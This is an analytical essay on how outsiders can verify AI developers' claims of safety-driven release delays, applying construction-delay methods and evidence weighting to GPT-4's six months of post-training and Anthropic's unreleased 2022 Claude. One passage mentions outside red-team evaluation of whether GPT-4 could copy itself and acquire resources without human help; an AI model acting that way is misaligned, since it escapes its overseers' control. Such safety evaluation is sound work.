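# Checking AI Developers' Claims That They Delayed or Withheld Releases for Safety

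## What a claimed safety delay means and how its length is defined

Developers of large AI models sometimes say that they kept a model back because it was not yet safe to release. The claim compares two dates. One is the day the model came out, which anybody can look up. The other is the day it would have come out if safety had not been an issue. That day never arrived, so nobody outside the company can check it directly. Any period in which a developer says it kept a model or a feature from release for safety reasons is a safety hold. Several such claims have drawn attention:

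- March 2023, GPT-4: six months of work "iteratively aligning" the model before launch, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4*, the launch announcement.
- March 2023, the first Claude: according to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company trained the model in spring 2022 and put safety research ahead of public deployment.
- February 2024, video generation: OpenAI showed Sora, which makes video from text, and at first gave access only to testers and some artists.
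- March 2024, voice cloning: OpenAI previewed Voice Engine, which imitates a speaker from a short recording, and did not release it widely.
- April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview: Anthropic gave the model to selected partners only, because of its skill at hacking, according to *The Deferral Trap*.
- September and November 2026, the pauses: OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic put off training its next model, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

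### From training to release

A language model goes through two stages of training. In pre-training, the first and largest, it learns to predict the next word across a very large dataset of text. The resulting base model makes a poor product because it may answer a question or may continue the text in some quite different way. Post-training makes the model usable and teaches it to refuse harmful requests. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's outputs and the model is trained further to produce the kinds they prefer. OpenAI credited GPT-4's abilities mainly to pre-training. Post-training gave control over how the model responds, but it did not improve the model's exam results and, without special effort, lowered them.

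Testing can run alongside training for months, so the number of months a company spent on testing does not show how many months testing added to the schedule. Red teaming, for example, is structured testing by people who try to make the model misbehave. For GPT-4, OpenAI engaged more than 50 outside experts in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk, according to its *GPT-4 System Card*. (A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's testing and safeguards at release.) OpenAI used the experts' findings in further training. For instance, it collected extra data so that the model would better refuse requests about making dangerous chemicals, and then tested again. For GPT-4o, a later model, outside testers started on early checkpoints, which are versions saved partway through development. By the fourth phase, 65 of them were working on final candidates, according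 to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*.

A launch also needs things that have little to do with how the model behaves, such as enough computers to serve the users, a working product around the model, a price and a marketing plan. *Was releasing Claude 3 net negative*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers what would happen if competition made OpenAI launch its next model three months early. The time would have to come out of pre-training, post-training, red teaming or product development. The post argues that the cut would probably fall on red teaming or product work, because a model with too little training would not beat its rival. If that is right, testing is one of the stages a company can most easily shorten or lengthen to change the launch date.

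"Delayed for safety" can describe four situations. A late release reaches the public later than it otherwise would have. A withheld product has not been released to the public and may never be. Restricted access means that only selected customers or partners can use the product, so the developer may still earn money and learn from real use. A pause in training stops or postpones work on a model before there is a finished product to release.

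Journalists conflated delays in training with delays in release on 30 November 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay about the company's next model. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reported that pre-training would begin in January instead of November. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) also described a delay in training. Johnson (2026) covered the same essay in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, but the article's summary stated that the company was delaying its "model release by six weeks". According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic had both paused the general release of new advanced models and moved back the early training of the next one.

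Starting a training run six weeks late does not necessarily delay the release by six weeks. Staff can use the time to prepare data and code so that the run goes faster, or the company can shorten a later step. The delay can also grow. Johnson quotes Amodei reserving the right to extend it if the company was not satisfied with its safety and security progress by January.

A company may use a model internally while withholding it from the public. By the day GPT-4 launched, OpenAI was already using it for customer support, sales, content moderation and programming. Anthropic used the first Claude for research. Scripps News reported that the steps Amodei announced in November 2026 included a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a newly trained model to research future ones. A release date would not reflect this delay in internal use.

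### Why the length matters

People care how long a hold lasted because they want to know how much the developer gave up. A costly signal is an act that shows a commitment is sincere because an insincere party would not accept the loss it involves. The idea has a long history in the study of conflict between states. A government that cares little about a dispute has reason to pretend that it cares a great deal, so its statements reveal little about how much it cares. Economic sanctions reveal more because they also hurt the country that imposes them, and Game Theory 101's *How can highly resolved actors convince others about how much they care* argues that only a government that does care will accept that harm.

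Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied the idea to AI in an October 2023 brief for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, and one of their case studies concerns the release of language models. Their definition differs slightly. They define a costly signal as a statement or action whose sender would suffer a political, reputational or monetary loss by backing down. They describe four mechanisms. Tying hands means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break. Sunk costs are built in from the start. Installment costs fall due later, for example through continuing verification. Reducible costs come up front, but the sender can recover them over time.

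A hold can be a costly signal in more than one of these ways. Sales lost during the hold are a sunk cost. If customers buy three months later, or the developer's reputation for caution wins over corporate buyers, the cost is reducible and the signal is weaker. A public promise not to release until the model passes a named test ties the developer's hands, but only if outsiders can tell whether it passed.

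An invented example shows why it matters how many days the launch actually moves. Suppose any developer gains 10 units of goodwill by announcing a hold and loses 1 unit for each day the launch moves. A careful developer values the added safety at 15 units, and a careless one values it at nothing. If the hold moves the launch by 12 days, the careless developer ends up 2 units worse off and would not choose it, while the careful developer still gains 13. If the hold moves the launch by 5 days, both come out ahead, so an outsider can't tell from the announcement which kind of developer made it. If the launch doesn't move at all, even the careless developer gains the full 10 units. For the announcement to distinguish the two, the number of days the launch moves, times the loss per day, must exceed what the announcement is worth to a careless developer.

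A developer's loss from each day of delay is hard to observe. Amodei has said that Anthropic lost the lead in consumer AI by holding back the first Claude, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. He called the six-week delay in 2026 substantial because the leading American developers are often only a few months apart, Mathur reported. Both remarks rest on the sensible premise that a developer loses more per day of delay in a close race, but they come from the person whose sincerity is in question.

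A safety hold can be honest even if the company lost nothing by waiting. The company may have been entirely willing to wait for its safety team and then found that it was waiting for servers anyway. But outsiders can learn little from such a hold about what the company would do when it had a lot to lose by waiting.

### The counterfactual release date

The counterfactual release date is the date on which the developer would have released the model had the safety reason not existed. The attributable delay is the actual release date minus the counterfactual release date. If a company launches only when every task is complete, both dates follow from the finishing dates of the tasks:

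attributable delay = latest finish of all tasks − latest finish of all tasks except safety

Suppose every team working on a model, including the safety team, starts on day 0. The model reaches product quality on day 150, serving capacity is ready on day 170, and marketing is ready on day 180. The safety team finishes on day 200, and the model launches that day. Without the safety work, it would have launched on day 180. The delay attributable to safety is therefore 20 days, although the company can truthfully say that it did 200 days of safety work.

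Now let the servers arrive late, on day 210, and leave everything else alone.

| | Capacity ready on day 170 | Capacity ready on day 210 |
|---|---|---|
| Product quality | 150 | 150 |
| Serving capacity | 170 | 210 |
| Marketing | 180 | 180 |
| Safety | 200 | 200 |
| Actual release | 200 | 210 |
| Release without the safety task | 180 | 210 |
| Attributable delay | 20 days | 0 days |

The safety team has done the same work and finished on the same day, but the delay is now zero. Between the two cases, each day that the servers are late past day 180 shortens the delay by one day. If capacity were ready on day 190, the delay would be 10 days.

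The binding constraint is the last task to finish, which sets the release date. That task is the safety work if the servers come on day 170 and serving capacity if they come on day 210. A concurrent cause is a second reason, such as missing computing capacity, that would have held up the release for some or all of the same period.

The formula makes a claim easier to refute than to confirm. To confirm the 20 days, an outsider would need to know that quality, capacity and marketing were all ready by day 180. Finding one other task that would have finished on day 200 or later is enough to refute the claim, and news of a server shortage, for example, tends to leak.

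The second term, however, needs the dates on which the other tasks would have finished without any safety work, which may differ from the recorded dates. Suppose the servers were ready on day 210, but would have been ready on day 185 if the company had not lent its infrastructure engineers to the safety team. The counterfactual release date is then day 185 and the attributable delay is 25 days, whereas the recorded dates give zero. Mathur reported a similar shift of staff at Anthropic, whose safety push in 2026 drew technical staff mainly from its reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference teams. Inference is the work of running models for users.

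### How construction disputes handle the same problem

Builders and their clients have long argued over this subtraction. A contractor who finishes late usually owes the client a fixed sum for each day or week of delay. If the client caused the delay, perhaps by changing the design, the contractor can claim an extension of time, and someone then has to work out how late the building would have been anyway. Parties in England and elsewhere can consult the Society of Construction Law's *Delay and Disruption Protocol* (2017), which describes the methods for doing this and recommends how to choose among them.

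Its central idea is the critical path, the longest sequence of activities from the start of a project to its end. A delay to any activity on that path delays the whole project unless somebody speeds up or reorders the work. Activities off the path have float, the time they can slip without moving the completion date. In the example above, with servers ready on day 170, marketing had 20 days of float, serving capacity had 30, and safety had none. With servers ready on day 210, safety had 10 days of float. Under the Society's rule, a contractor gets extra time for a client's interference only to the extent that the interference uses up the float and pushes back completion.

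Concurrent delay is contentious. In the Society's example, a building is due on 21 January, but the contractor's failings will push completion to 25 February. A few weeks later the client orders a change that, taken alone, would have delayed completion from 1 February to 14 February. Some older English appeal cases support counting both events as causes of the delay in those two weeks. More recent lower-court decisions treat the client's change as causing no delay, because the building would have been finished after 14 February anyway. The Society recommends the second reading but adds that an appeal court could still change the position.

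For an AI release, if a shortage of servers replaces the contractor's failings and safety testing replaces the client's change, the testing adds no delay. If the dates are swapped, so that the servers arrive on 14 February and the testing lasts until 25 February, the testing adds 11 days.

The formula has a gap when two tasks finish on the same day. If safety and serving capacity both end on day 200, taking away either one alone changes nothing, so the formula assigns zero days to each, although together they pushed the launch back 20 days from the day marketing was ready. In construction, a contractor whose own delay coincides with the client's gets an extension of time, but recovers its extra costs only if it can separate those the client caused from those it would have borne anyway. The Society notes that in most cases this means payment only for the period by which the client's delay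 exceeds the contractor's own. A developer that mentions safety to excuse a late product is asking for something like the extension. The stricter rule for costs better fits a developer that mentions safety as proof of what it gave up, because that request is closer to a claim for money.

Analysts of construction delay call this subtraction the "but-for" or collapsed as-built method. They take the record of how the project went, remove the disputed event and recalculate the completion date. The Society of Construction Law notes that the method is limited because the date moves back only to the end of the next-latest chain of work. In the example, it moves from day 200 to day 180. The method also needs a detailed record of which tasks depended on which, and such a record rarely exists even on a building site.

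In the Society's view, a contractor who lists the client's interventions and then claims all the lateness visible at the time has not demonstrated anything. A company makes the same kind of claim when it offers "We spent six months on safety" as the length of a delay. For disputes that arise after the event, the Society considers it generally more reliable to start from the delay and look for every possible cause than to start from one chosen event and trace its effects. Under the guidance, a contractor who says it would have finished early can recover money for being stopped only if its plan was realistic and the client knew of it when they signed the contract. By the same reasoning, a launch date that a company hoped for but could not have met is no use as a counterfactual.

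Contractors also slow down on purpose when another part of the job is late, because there is no point in rushing. The trade calls this pacing, and the Society recommends that a contractor who intends to do it notify the client and give reasons. Pacing can mislead anyone who checks a safety hold by looking at dates. Suppose a marketing team could be ready on day 180 but knows the safety tests will run until day 200, so it books its launch event for day 200. From outside, marketing and safety appear to have finished together, and the safety tests appear to have caused no delay, when they delayed the release by 20 days.

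Construction disputes have advantages that the AI cases lack. The contract fixes a completion date in advance, both sides usually hold copies of the schedule, and an adjudicator can ask for documents. Most importantly, there may be contemporaneous records, made at the time of the decision, before anyone knew how it would turn out. The Society insists that progress and delay be recorded as the work proceeds. Outsiders who want to judge an AI developer mostly have retrospective accounts, given after the outcome was known. The Society warns that even with good records, delay analysis is rarely precise to within a few days. For AI releases, even a margin of weeks would often be optimistic.

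### Where the formula strains

The arithmetic assumes that tasks can be identified as safety work, which is hard with post-training. OpenAI credited the same six months of work on GPT-4 with better factuality, steerability and refusals, and a company with no interest in safety would still have wanted the first two. Even the refusal training was only partly about safety. OpenAI rewarded the model for refusing forbidden requests, but also trained it not to refuse permitted ones, which is plainly a matter of product quality.

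The delay attributable to safety depends on when a developer that cared only about selling the product would have stopped work. If post-training ended on day 200 and quality alone would have justified continuing until day 190, the attributable delay is 10 days. When nobody can separate the safety work from the quality work, the fair answer is a range from 0 days, if all of it counts as quality, to 20 days, if all of it counts as safety. A purely commercial developer would do some red teaming, because a chatbot that produces hate speech is bad for business. That part also counts as quality work, whatever the company calls it.

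Sometimes a hold ends without any safety task being finished. Anthropic wrote that it began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the public state of the art had become smaller, which could happen without any team at Anthropic completing a task. The formula still works if the date on which that condition was met replaces the finish date of the safety task. One complication is that the progress by other companies that made release seem safer also gave Anthropic a commercial reason to release.

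A product that is still withheld has no release date, so its delay has no final length. An outsider can count from the counterfactual release date to the present and call the result a minimum. But there may be no counterfactual release date, because some research models never had a planned launch and others would have cost too much to sell. When a developer restricts access to a model, the delay has to be calculated separately for the partners who received it and the public that did not. If the partners received it promptly, their delay might be zero while the public's is still growing.

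When a company has only just announced a pause, the pause's length is a forecast. Construction analysts separate prospective analysis, which estimates an event's likely effect on the then-current schedule, from retrospective analysis, which measures its actual effect. The Society of Construction Law expects the two to differ and does not treat that as a sign of error. Anthropic's six weeks were a prospective figure for the start of training, and nobody could yet calculate the retrospective figure for the release.

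### Weighing a piece of evidence

Hardly anyone outside a developer will ever see its full schedule, so outsiders have to judge a hold from fragments, such as a date in a technical document, a rival's launch, or a former employee's recollection. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly each fragment bears on the claim. It is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 does neither. Multiplying the earlier odds that the claim is true by this ratio gives the updated odds.

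The claim under test is that the model would have come out earlier but for the safety reason. This can be false even if the safety work was real, thorough and useful, because some other task would have held up the launch just as long. A long description of red teaming in a system card is therefore weak evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95 per cent of developers with a true claim would publish such a description, and 90 per cent of those with a false one. The likelihood ratio is about 1.06, so somebody who began at even odds should move from 50 per cent to about 51. A company calendar written before the hold is much stronger evidence if it shows a launch fixed for day 180 and servers reserved from that day. If a document like that would exist in 40 per cent of the true cases and 5 per cent of the false ones, the ratio is 8, and the same person should move to 89 per cent.

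The news reports of 30 November 2026 are all based on one essay by Amodei, so five articles repeating his account of the delay count as one piece of evidence.

The same piece of evidence can also support one version of a claim and weaken another. The calendar that set the launch for day 180 makes a 20-day delay much more believable, but it is evidence against a claim that safety delayed the release by 200 days.

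## Training completion dates: GPT-4's six months of safety work

OpenAI wrote in GPT-4's system card that the model finished training in August 2022, which gives outsiders a rough starting date for measuring how long the company held the model before release. That same month, OpenAI began recruiting the more than 50 outside experts who red-teamed it. On 10 March 2023, having already tested several similar versions, OpenAI ran its own adversarial tests on GPT-4-launch, the version it released on 14 March.

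OpenAI named only the month in which training ended, so the interval between then and release is a range. Counting from 1 August gives 225 days and counting from 31 August gives 195, or roughly six and a half to seven and a half months. OpenAI also wrote in the card that it had been iterating on GPT-4 and its deployment plan since early August, which might narrow the range. If that work began only after training, then training ended by about 10 August and the interval was at least 216 days. But OpenAI also ran safety tests on checkpoints from before the end of training, so the iteration may have started before training ended, and the wider range is safer.

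### Eight months or six

OpenAI has given two figures for the length of the safety work. In its launch announcement, which Willison (2023) quoted in part on his blog the same day, the company gave six months. The figure in the system card was apparently eight months at first. Readers on the forum LessWrong copied out a passage in which OpenAI wrote that it had spent "eight months" on safety research, risk assessment and iteration. A page of GPT-4 data on LifeArchitect.ai has the same sentence, also with "eight months". The figure in the current edition of the card is six months.

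The current edition can't be the launch text, because it mentions DALL-E 3, an image generator that OpenAI released later in 2023. The note about expert forecasters is number 25 in the passage copied on LessWrong but number 26 in the current edition, where a new note 25 explains that some safety work, such as testing earlier checkpoints, began before the six months. So OpenAI shortened the period and also acknowledged work outside it. Two copies agree, so a copying error is unlikely, but only the first edition of the file would confirm the original wording.

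Neither figure matches the interval. Eight months before 14 March is 14 July 2022, when GPT-4 was still in training. The number makes sense if it counts the calendar months from August to March, including both, and the page on LifeArchitect.ai explains it that way. Six months before the launch is 14 September, between 14 and 44 days after training ended. The six months could be the main period of work after a short start-up, or a round number. The two figures differ by 62 days, so the company's description of the period has a margin of error of about two months.

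OpenAI did not write in any of these passages that GPT-4 would otherwise have come out sooner. On its product page, OpenAI (2023) wrote that it spent six months making the model "safer and more aligned", which describes how much work it did. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) credits GPT-4's safer responses to a six-month alignment effort, but this repeats OpenAI's account, so it adds no evidence for the claim.

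### Racing risk and the forecasters' advice

The sentence about six months comes from the card's discussion of what OpenAI calls acceleration risk, the danger that competition between developers will lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring powerful AI sooner. OpenAI wrote that this risk was "one of the reasons" it spent the six months, but did not say how much of that time was due to each reason.

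A company that delays a release to fix a model's answers to dangerous questions can release it when the fixes work, but a delay meant to reduce racing risk by not provoking rivals is useful even if nobody does any work in the meantime. In the formula for attributable delay, the decision to wait for that reason would count as a safety task that finishes on whatever day the company picks.

OpenAI recruited forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions and asked them how changes to the launch's timing, its publicity and how the model was sold might affect measurable signs of acceleration. They predicted that delaying GPT-4 by a further six months would reduce acceleration, as would publicizing it more quietly than GPT-3.

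OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023 rather than waiting a further six months, until September. It explained that quieter publicity has a limited effect when the public can easily use a new ability, but it gave no reason for rejecting the extra delay. It also did not publish the size of the predicted reduction in racing risk, so outsiders can't judge whether the decision was reasonable. That OpenAI asked about timing at all is some evidence that it saw the launch date as something it could move for safety. But it launched while its own forecasters still saw a benefit in waiting longer, so racing risk alone did not determine the March date.

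### What "finished training" means

"Finished training" almost certainly means that pre-training was complete. If it meant that the whole model was complete, GPT-4 would have sat ready for use for about seven months. Ryan Lowe, who co-led the OpenAI team that works on making AI systems do what people want, told Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'*, that after pre-training GPT-4, the company spent about six months fine-tuning it to be safer and easier to use.

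Lowe said that some of the feedback used to refine GPT-4 came from ChatGPT users. OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until 30 November 2022, so it must still have been changing GPT-4 at least three months after the model's training had supposedly finished. This is consistent with the card, where OpenAI wrote that it trained on ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as false.

It is harder to know how soon after August a usable version existed. The outside experts found it hard to get useful results from the base model, so OpenAI's analysis concentrated on GPT-4-early, a version it had fine-tuned to follow instructions, and the later GPT-4-launch. If GPT-4-early was ready within weeks, OpenAI could conceivably have sold it by the autumn, although it was far from the model that came out in March.

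### The work after August

OpenAI described its post-training step by step. Human trainers wrote good answers to sample prompts, called demonstrations, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 to imitate them. Trainers then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt from best to worst. OpenAI used these rankings to build a reward model, a separate system that predicts how much an average rater would like an answer. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which GPT-4 produced answers, the reward model scored them, and the training adjusted GPT-4 towards the kinds of answers that scored well.

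The safety work made GPT-4 safer but left it prone to both answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives examples of both from early versions of the model. One response gave general advice on how to make a bomb, and another refused to tell a user where to find cheap cigarettes, which is legal and fairly ordinary information.

OpenAI dealt with both problems through what it calls rule-based reward models, in which GPT-4 itself classifies an answer according to a written rubric. The answer might be classified, for example, as a refusal in the preferred style, an evasive refusal, a reply with forbidden content or a safe and helpful reply. OpenAI used these classifications to give extra rewards for refusing harmful requests and for answering safe ones. It also had its models rewrite forbidden requests as nearly identical permitted ones,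 to teach GPT-4 to tell them apart, and collected rankings from people who were trying to trick the model into producing forbidden content.

OpenAI used other data to reduce false statements. For questions about the world, it used ChatGPT answers that users had flagged, along with further comparisons from human raters. For tasks in which the model should use only a supplied text, GPT-4 generated the training material. It answered a prompt, listed anything it had made up, rewrote the answer and checked the new version, repeating the cycle up to five times if needed. OpenAI then added each pair of original and corrected answers to the reward model's training data.

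As one safety measure, OpenAI removed much of the inappropriate erotic text from GPT-4's pre-training data. It must have done this before August, so the filtering accounts for none of the time between August and March.

A purely commercial company would also have done some of the post-August work. The table sorts the main tasks by whether they mostly served safety, mostly served product quality, or served both.

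| Work after August 2022 | Mostly served | OpenAI's published result |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming by outside experts, and retraining on their findings | Safety | Better refusals of requests about dangerous chemicals |
| Rewards for refusing forbidden requests | Safety | 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to disallowed requests |
| Training against attempts to trick the model | Safety | More robust, but still possible to trick |
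| Demonstrations and rankings for ordinary prompts | Quality | Raters preferred its answers to GPT-3.5's on 70.2% of prompts |
| Longer context and better problem-solving | Quality | Improvements over the versions that some outside testers had |
| Rewards for answering harmless requests | Quality | Example of the cigarette question |
| Training against false statements | Both | 19 percentage points better than GPT-3.5 on one internal test |
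| Handling of sensitive topics such as medical advice | Both | Followed OpenAI's policies 29% more often than GPT-3.5 |

The 70.2 per cent is a fairly clean measure of quality. According to the technical report, OpenAI collected 5,214 prompts from users of ChatGPT and of its API, the service through which programmers use its models, and had people compare the two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. It first removed prompts with disallowed or sensitive content, so refusing a dangerous request could not have raised the score. The figure does depend on the comparison model, and was 61.1 per cent against GPT-3.5 Turbo, a newer version of GPT-3.5, according to the system card.

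The 82 per cent is harder to interpret because it compares GPT-4 at launch with GPT-3.5, not with GPT-4 as it stood in August. Suppose GPT-3.5 complied with 100 of the forbidden requests in some set, so that GPT-4-launch complied with 18. If GPT-4 in August would have complied with 40, the safety work removed 22, and if it would have complied with 150, the work removed 132. The second case may be closer, because GPT-4-early had only minimal safety training. Either way, the size of an improvement doesn't show how many days it took.

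The comparison is better for factual accuracy. TruthfulQA is a public test that offers models tempting but false answers. OpenAI reported that its work on false statements raised accuracy on such tests from about 30 per cent for an earlier version to about 60 per cent. The base model had done only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, and the large gain came after post-training. Greater accuracy is valuable for safety because people may act on false information, but it also makes a much better product to sell.

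Post-training also made GPT-4's confidence a less reliable guide to its accuracy. On a set of exam questions, the average gap between the two was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 after post-training. OpenAI did not separate the effect of safety training from that of helpfulness training, and probably could not have done so easily, because a single reinforcement learning process used both kinds of reward.

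### Held back, or still being finished

The seven months have two possible explanations. OpenAI may have had a model it could sell by the autumn of 2022 and delayed its release until March to make it safe. Or it may have been doing the post-training that any product needs, with safety testing running alongside.

Some evidence supports the reading that OpenAI held GPT-4 back. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told Kahn that the company felt GPT-4 was appropriate to release because of its safety measures, terms of use and monitoring for misuse, and because the model did better on hallucination and on resisting attempts to bypass its guardrails. He was defending the launch on the day it happened, but he did describe safety as a condition of release. OpenAI could also have prepared the other parts of a launch early. In the technical report, OpenAI said it had used far smaller models to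 predict GPT-4's final score on its main training measure shortly after the run began. Managers who know roughly how good a model will be can plan the product around it before pre-training ends.

The reading that OpenAI spent the six months finishing the model fits more of the details, including Lowe's description of the work as making GPT-4 safer and easier to use. OpenAI also disclosed that the final model could take in more text at once, and in some cases solved problems better, than the versions it gave to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #4*, criticised OpenAI for releasing the improved model without repeating the test. The improvements show that OpenAI was still working on GPT-4's abilities as well as its safety after outsiders had begun testing it.

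The same steps are routine for later models. In the system card for GPT-4.5, OpenAI (2025) listed training on demonstrations and reinforcement learning from human feedback among its methods, which it described as similar to those used for GPT-4o. It took these steps even though it reported no significant increase in safety risk for GPT-4.5 compared with existing models. OpenAI would therefore have spent some time on them for GPT-4 even if it had not been worried about safety.

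To put limits on the delay, let *I* be the interval from the end of pre-training to release, which is 195 to 225 days. Let *f* be the number of days that a purely commercial OpenAI would have needed after pre-training to get the model, the servers and the launch ready. Then

attributable delay = *I* − *f*, or zero if *f* is as long as *I*

Nobody outside OpenAI knows *f*, which depends partly on how good a model the commercial company would have been willing to sell. The 30 days in the second row below are invented.

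| What a purely commercial OpenAI would have sold | Earliest release | Longest possible delay |
|---|---|---|
| The base model, on the day pre-training ended | 1 to 31 August 2022 | 195 to 225 days |
| A rough version that follows instructions, after 30 days | 31 August to 30 September 2022 | 165 to 195 days |
| A version refined with ChatGPT users' feedback | 30 November 2022 | 104 days |
| The model as released, if quality work lasted until launch | 14 March 2023 | 0 days |

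The top row gives the mathematical maximum, but selling the base model was not a realistic plan. The 104-day limit is also generous, because OpenAI needed time to collect feedback from ChatGPT users, turn it into training data and retrain the model. If that took 30 days, the limit falls to 74 days.

The delay would equal the full six months only if OpenAI had been ready to sell GPT-4 on 14 September 2022, at most 44 days after pre-training ended. That is conceivable, because it already sold access to its models through its API, and a careless developer might have offered programmers a rough version of GPT-4 there. But that would have been a different and worse product, released before ChatGPT had shown how large the market was.

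Limited server capacity could also mean that safety work caused only a short delay. OpenAI warned at launch that it expected to be short of capacity for GPT-4 even for subscribers paying $20 a month, although thezvi had heard no reports of users being unable to get in. If capacity was tight in March, an earlier launch would probably have had to be smaller.

A delay of zero to three and a half months fits the published facts better than a delay of six, mainly because OpenAI used feedback from ChatGPT. That feedback was not available before December, and it improved the product as well as its safety. The release date is slightly ambiguous, since Microsoft's Bing search engine was already running on a version of GPT-4 before 14 March.

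### Intervals for other models

GPT-4's interval would look ordinary if models whose developers made no special safety claim also took six or seven months to go from the end of pre-training to release. The average interval for such models would be a rough estimate of *f*. However, few developers publish the date pre-training ended, so outsiders often have to use a different date.

One substitute for a training completion date is the knowledge cut-off, the date of the latest material in the training data. OpenAI pre-trained GPT-4o on data up to October 2023 and released the model on 13 May 2024. Pre-training cannot have ended before OpenAI collected the last of the data, so at most 225 days passed between the end of pre-training and release, which is coincidentally also the maximum for GPT-4.

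A data cut-off can greatly overstate the time between the end of training and release. The vast majority of GPT-4's pre-training data ended in September 2021, according to its technical report. Counting from that date gives a maximum of 559 days, but pre-training finished in August 2022, so the true interval was less than half as long. The interval for GPT-4o may well have been much shorter than 225 days.

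| Model | Starting point | Public release | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, text | End of pre-training, August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | 195 to 225 days |
| GPT-4, image input | End of pre-training, August 2022 | September 2023 | 366 to 425 days |
| GPT-4o | Knowledge cut-off, October 2023 | 13 May 2024 | At most 225 days |
| First Claude | Training, spring 2022 | 14 March 2023 | 287 to 378 days |

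OpenAI released GPT-4's text and image input at different times, which allows a comparison within a single project. It announced in March 2023 that GPT-4 accepts images, but Kahn reported that at launch only Be My Eyes, an app for people with impaired vision, offered this feature. *A Survey of Large Language Models* dates the release of GPT-4V, the version with image input, to September 2023 and describes safe deployment as its focus. Image input therefore reached the public 171 to 200 days after text. The table assumes that pre-training for images ended in the same month as pre-training for text. The extra months cannot be due to pre-training the text model, which was over. They could be due to safety work on images or to the cost and effort of building the product, and the dates alone do not distinguish between these explanations.

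The interval for the first Claude is longer than the one for GPT-4's text version, but Anthropic says it held Claude back too, so Claude's interval can't serve as an example of normal practice. GPT-4o is the best candidate in the table, but its figure is only a maximum. Even a good average from later models would include some safety testing, since OpenAI also had outside testers working on GPT-4o before its release. Subtracting that average from GPT-4's interval would therefore miss any safety work that has since become routine.

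### Training logs and saved checkpoints

OpenAI probably has records that would narrow the range. Training logs would show the day pre-training ended, removing the 30-day uncertainty in *I*. Saved checkpoints could help estimate *f*, which matters more. In the card, OpenAI described building automatic tests for hate speech, self-harm advice and illicit advice to compare checkpoints during training.

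Suppose an auditor repeated the blind comparison with GPT-3.5 on versions of GPT-4 saved in December, January and March, and raters preferred GPT-4 on 69, 70 and 70.2 per cent of prompts. If the rate of responses to forbidden requests fell sharply over the same months, quality work was mostly finished by December and the later weeks look like safety work. If both measures had instead kept improving until March, the auditor could not separate the two kinds of work.

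Checkpoints would not show when OpenAI had enough servers or whether its managers would have been willing to sell the December version. They would also reflect how OpenAI actually divided its staff. Without the safety work, the people who wrote refusal rubrics in the autumn might have improved the product sooner.

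## Dated publications and later recollections: Anthropic's unreleased Claude of 2022

Outsiders have no training logs for Anthropic's first Claude either, but they do have papers the company published while it was building chat assistants. Some came out before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so Anthropic could not have written them to improve a story that only became worth telling after ChatGPT's success.

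### Anthropic's assistants before ChatGPT

In late 2021, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic experimented with a language model that had 52 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They got it to behave like a helpful, honest and harmless assistant by showing it sample conversations. In April 2022, Bai, Jones and colleagues published *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, in which they called the earlier work "step zero" and their own "step one".

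By then the assistant worked as a chatbot. Crowdworkers typed in a question or a task, picked the better of two replies, and continued the conversation from it. In other sessions they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one. Anthropic trained the assistant on these choices. For about five weeks it also retrained the assistant roughly once a week and gave the workers each new version. The team collected about 162,000 comparisons, or some 40,000 conversations at about four comparisons each.

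Crowdworkers preferred the best version's answers to those of professional writers about 57 per cent of the time, although Bai and colleagues warned that this probably did not represent performance on real tasks. In one of the paper's sample conversations, a researcher asks the assistant why a program on a server isn't responding to a shutdown signal. In another, the assistant drafts an email offering a job candidate a more senior role. So at least seven months before ChatGPT, Anthropic had a chatbot that could attempt ordinary office and programming tasks.

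Anthropic also had reasons for caution. The team had concentrated on how the assistant behaved on average and had not yet tackled its worst behaviour. Crowdworkers often preferred replies with web addresses that did not work, so their feedback was a poor way to discourage invented facts. Reinforcement learning was sometimes unstable, and the team had little experience of using it on large models. A developer might hold a model back for safety because of such faults, but they also make the model a worse product.

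This assistant may not have been Claude. Anthropic says it trained Claude in spring 2022, when the paper came out, but the paper describes models that the team had already trained and tested, and Claude may have been a later one. The paper is therefore strong evidence that Anthropic could build a chat assistant by April 2022, but weaker evidence that the company had the model it later said it had held back.

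Other companies were building such models too. Bai and colleagues compared their work with LaMDA, Google's conversational model, and InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Both used somewhat larger language models than Anthropic's.

The next relevant paper, *Constitutional AI* (2022), appeared in December, just after ChatGPT, although the research must have started earlier. Amodei explained the method in a July 2023 interview, printed in Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023). Anthropic gives the model a set of written principles, and a second copy of the model checks each answer against them. Anthropic then uses the results to train the model to follow the principles, so no person has to rate the answers.

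Amodei called this method one of the big ideas behind Claude. If so, the Claude that customers received in March 2023 was probably not the model Anthropic had in mid-2022, and some of the time in between went into training it better. Amodei said the method also helped a model to be informative on tricky questions without giving offence. A company that cared only about sales would have wanted that too, as with GPT-4's post-training.

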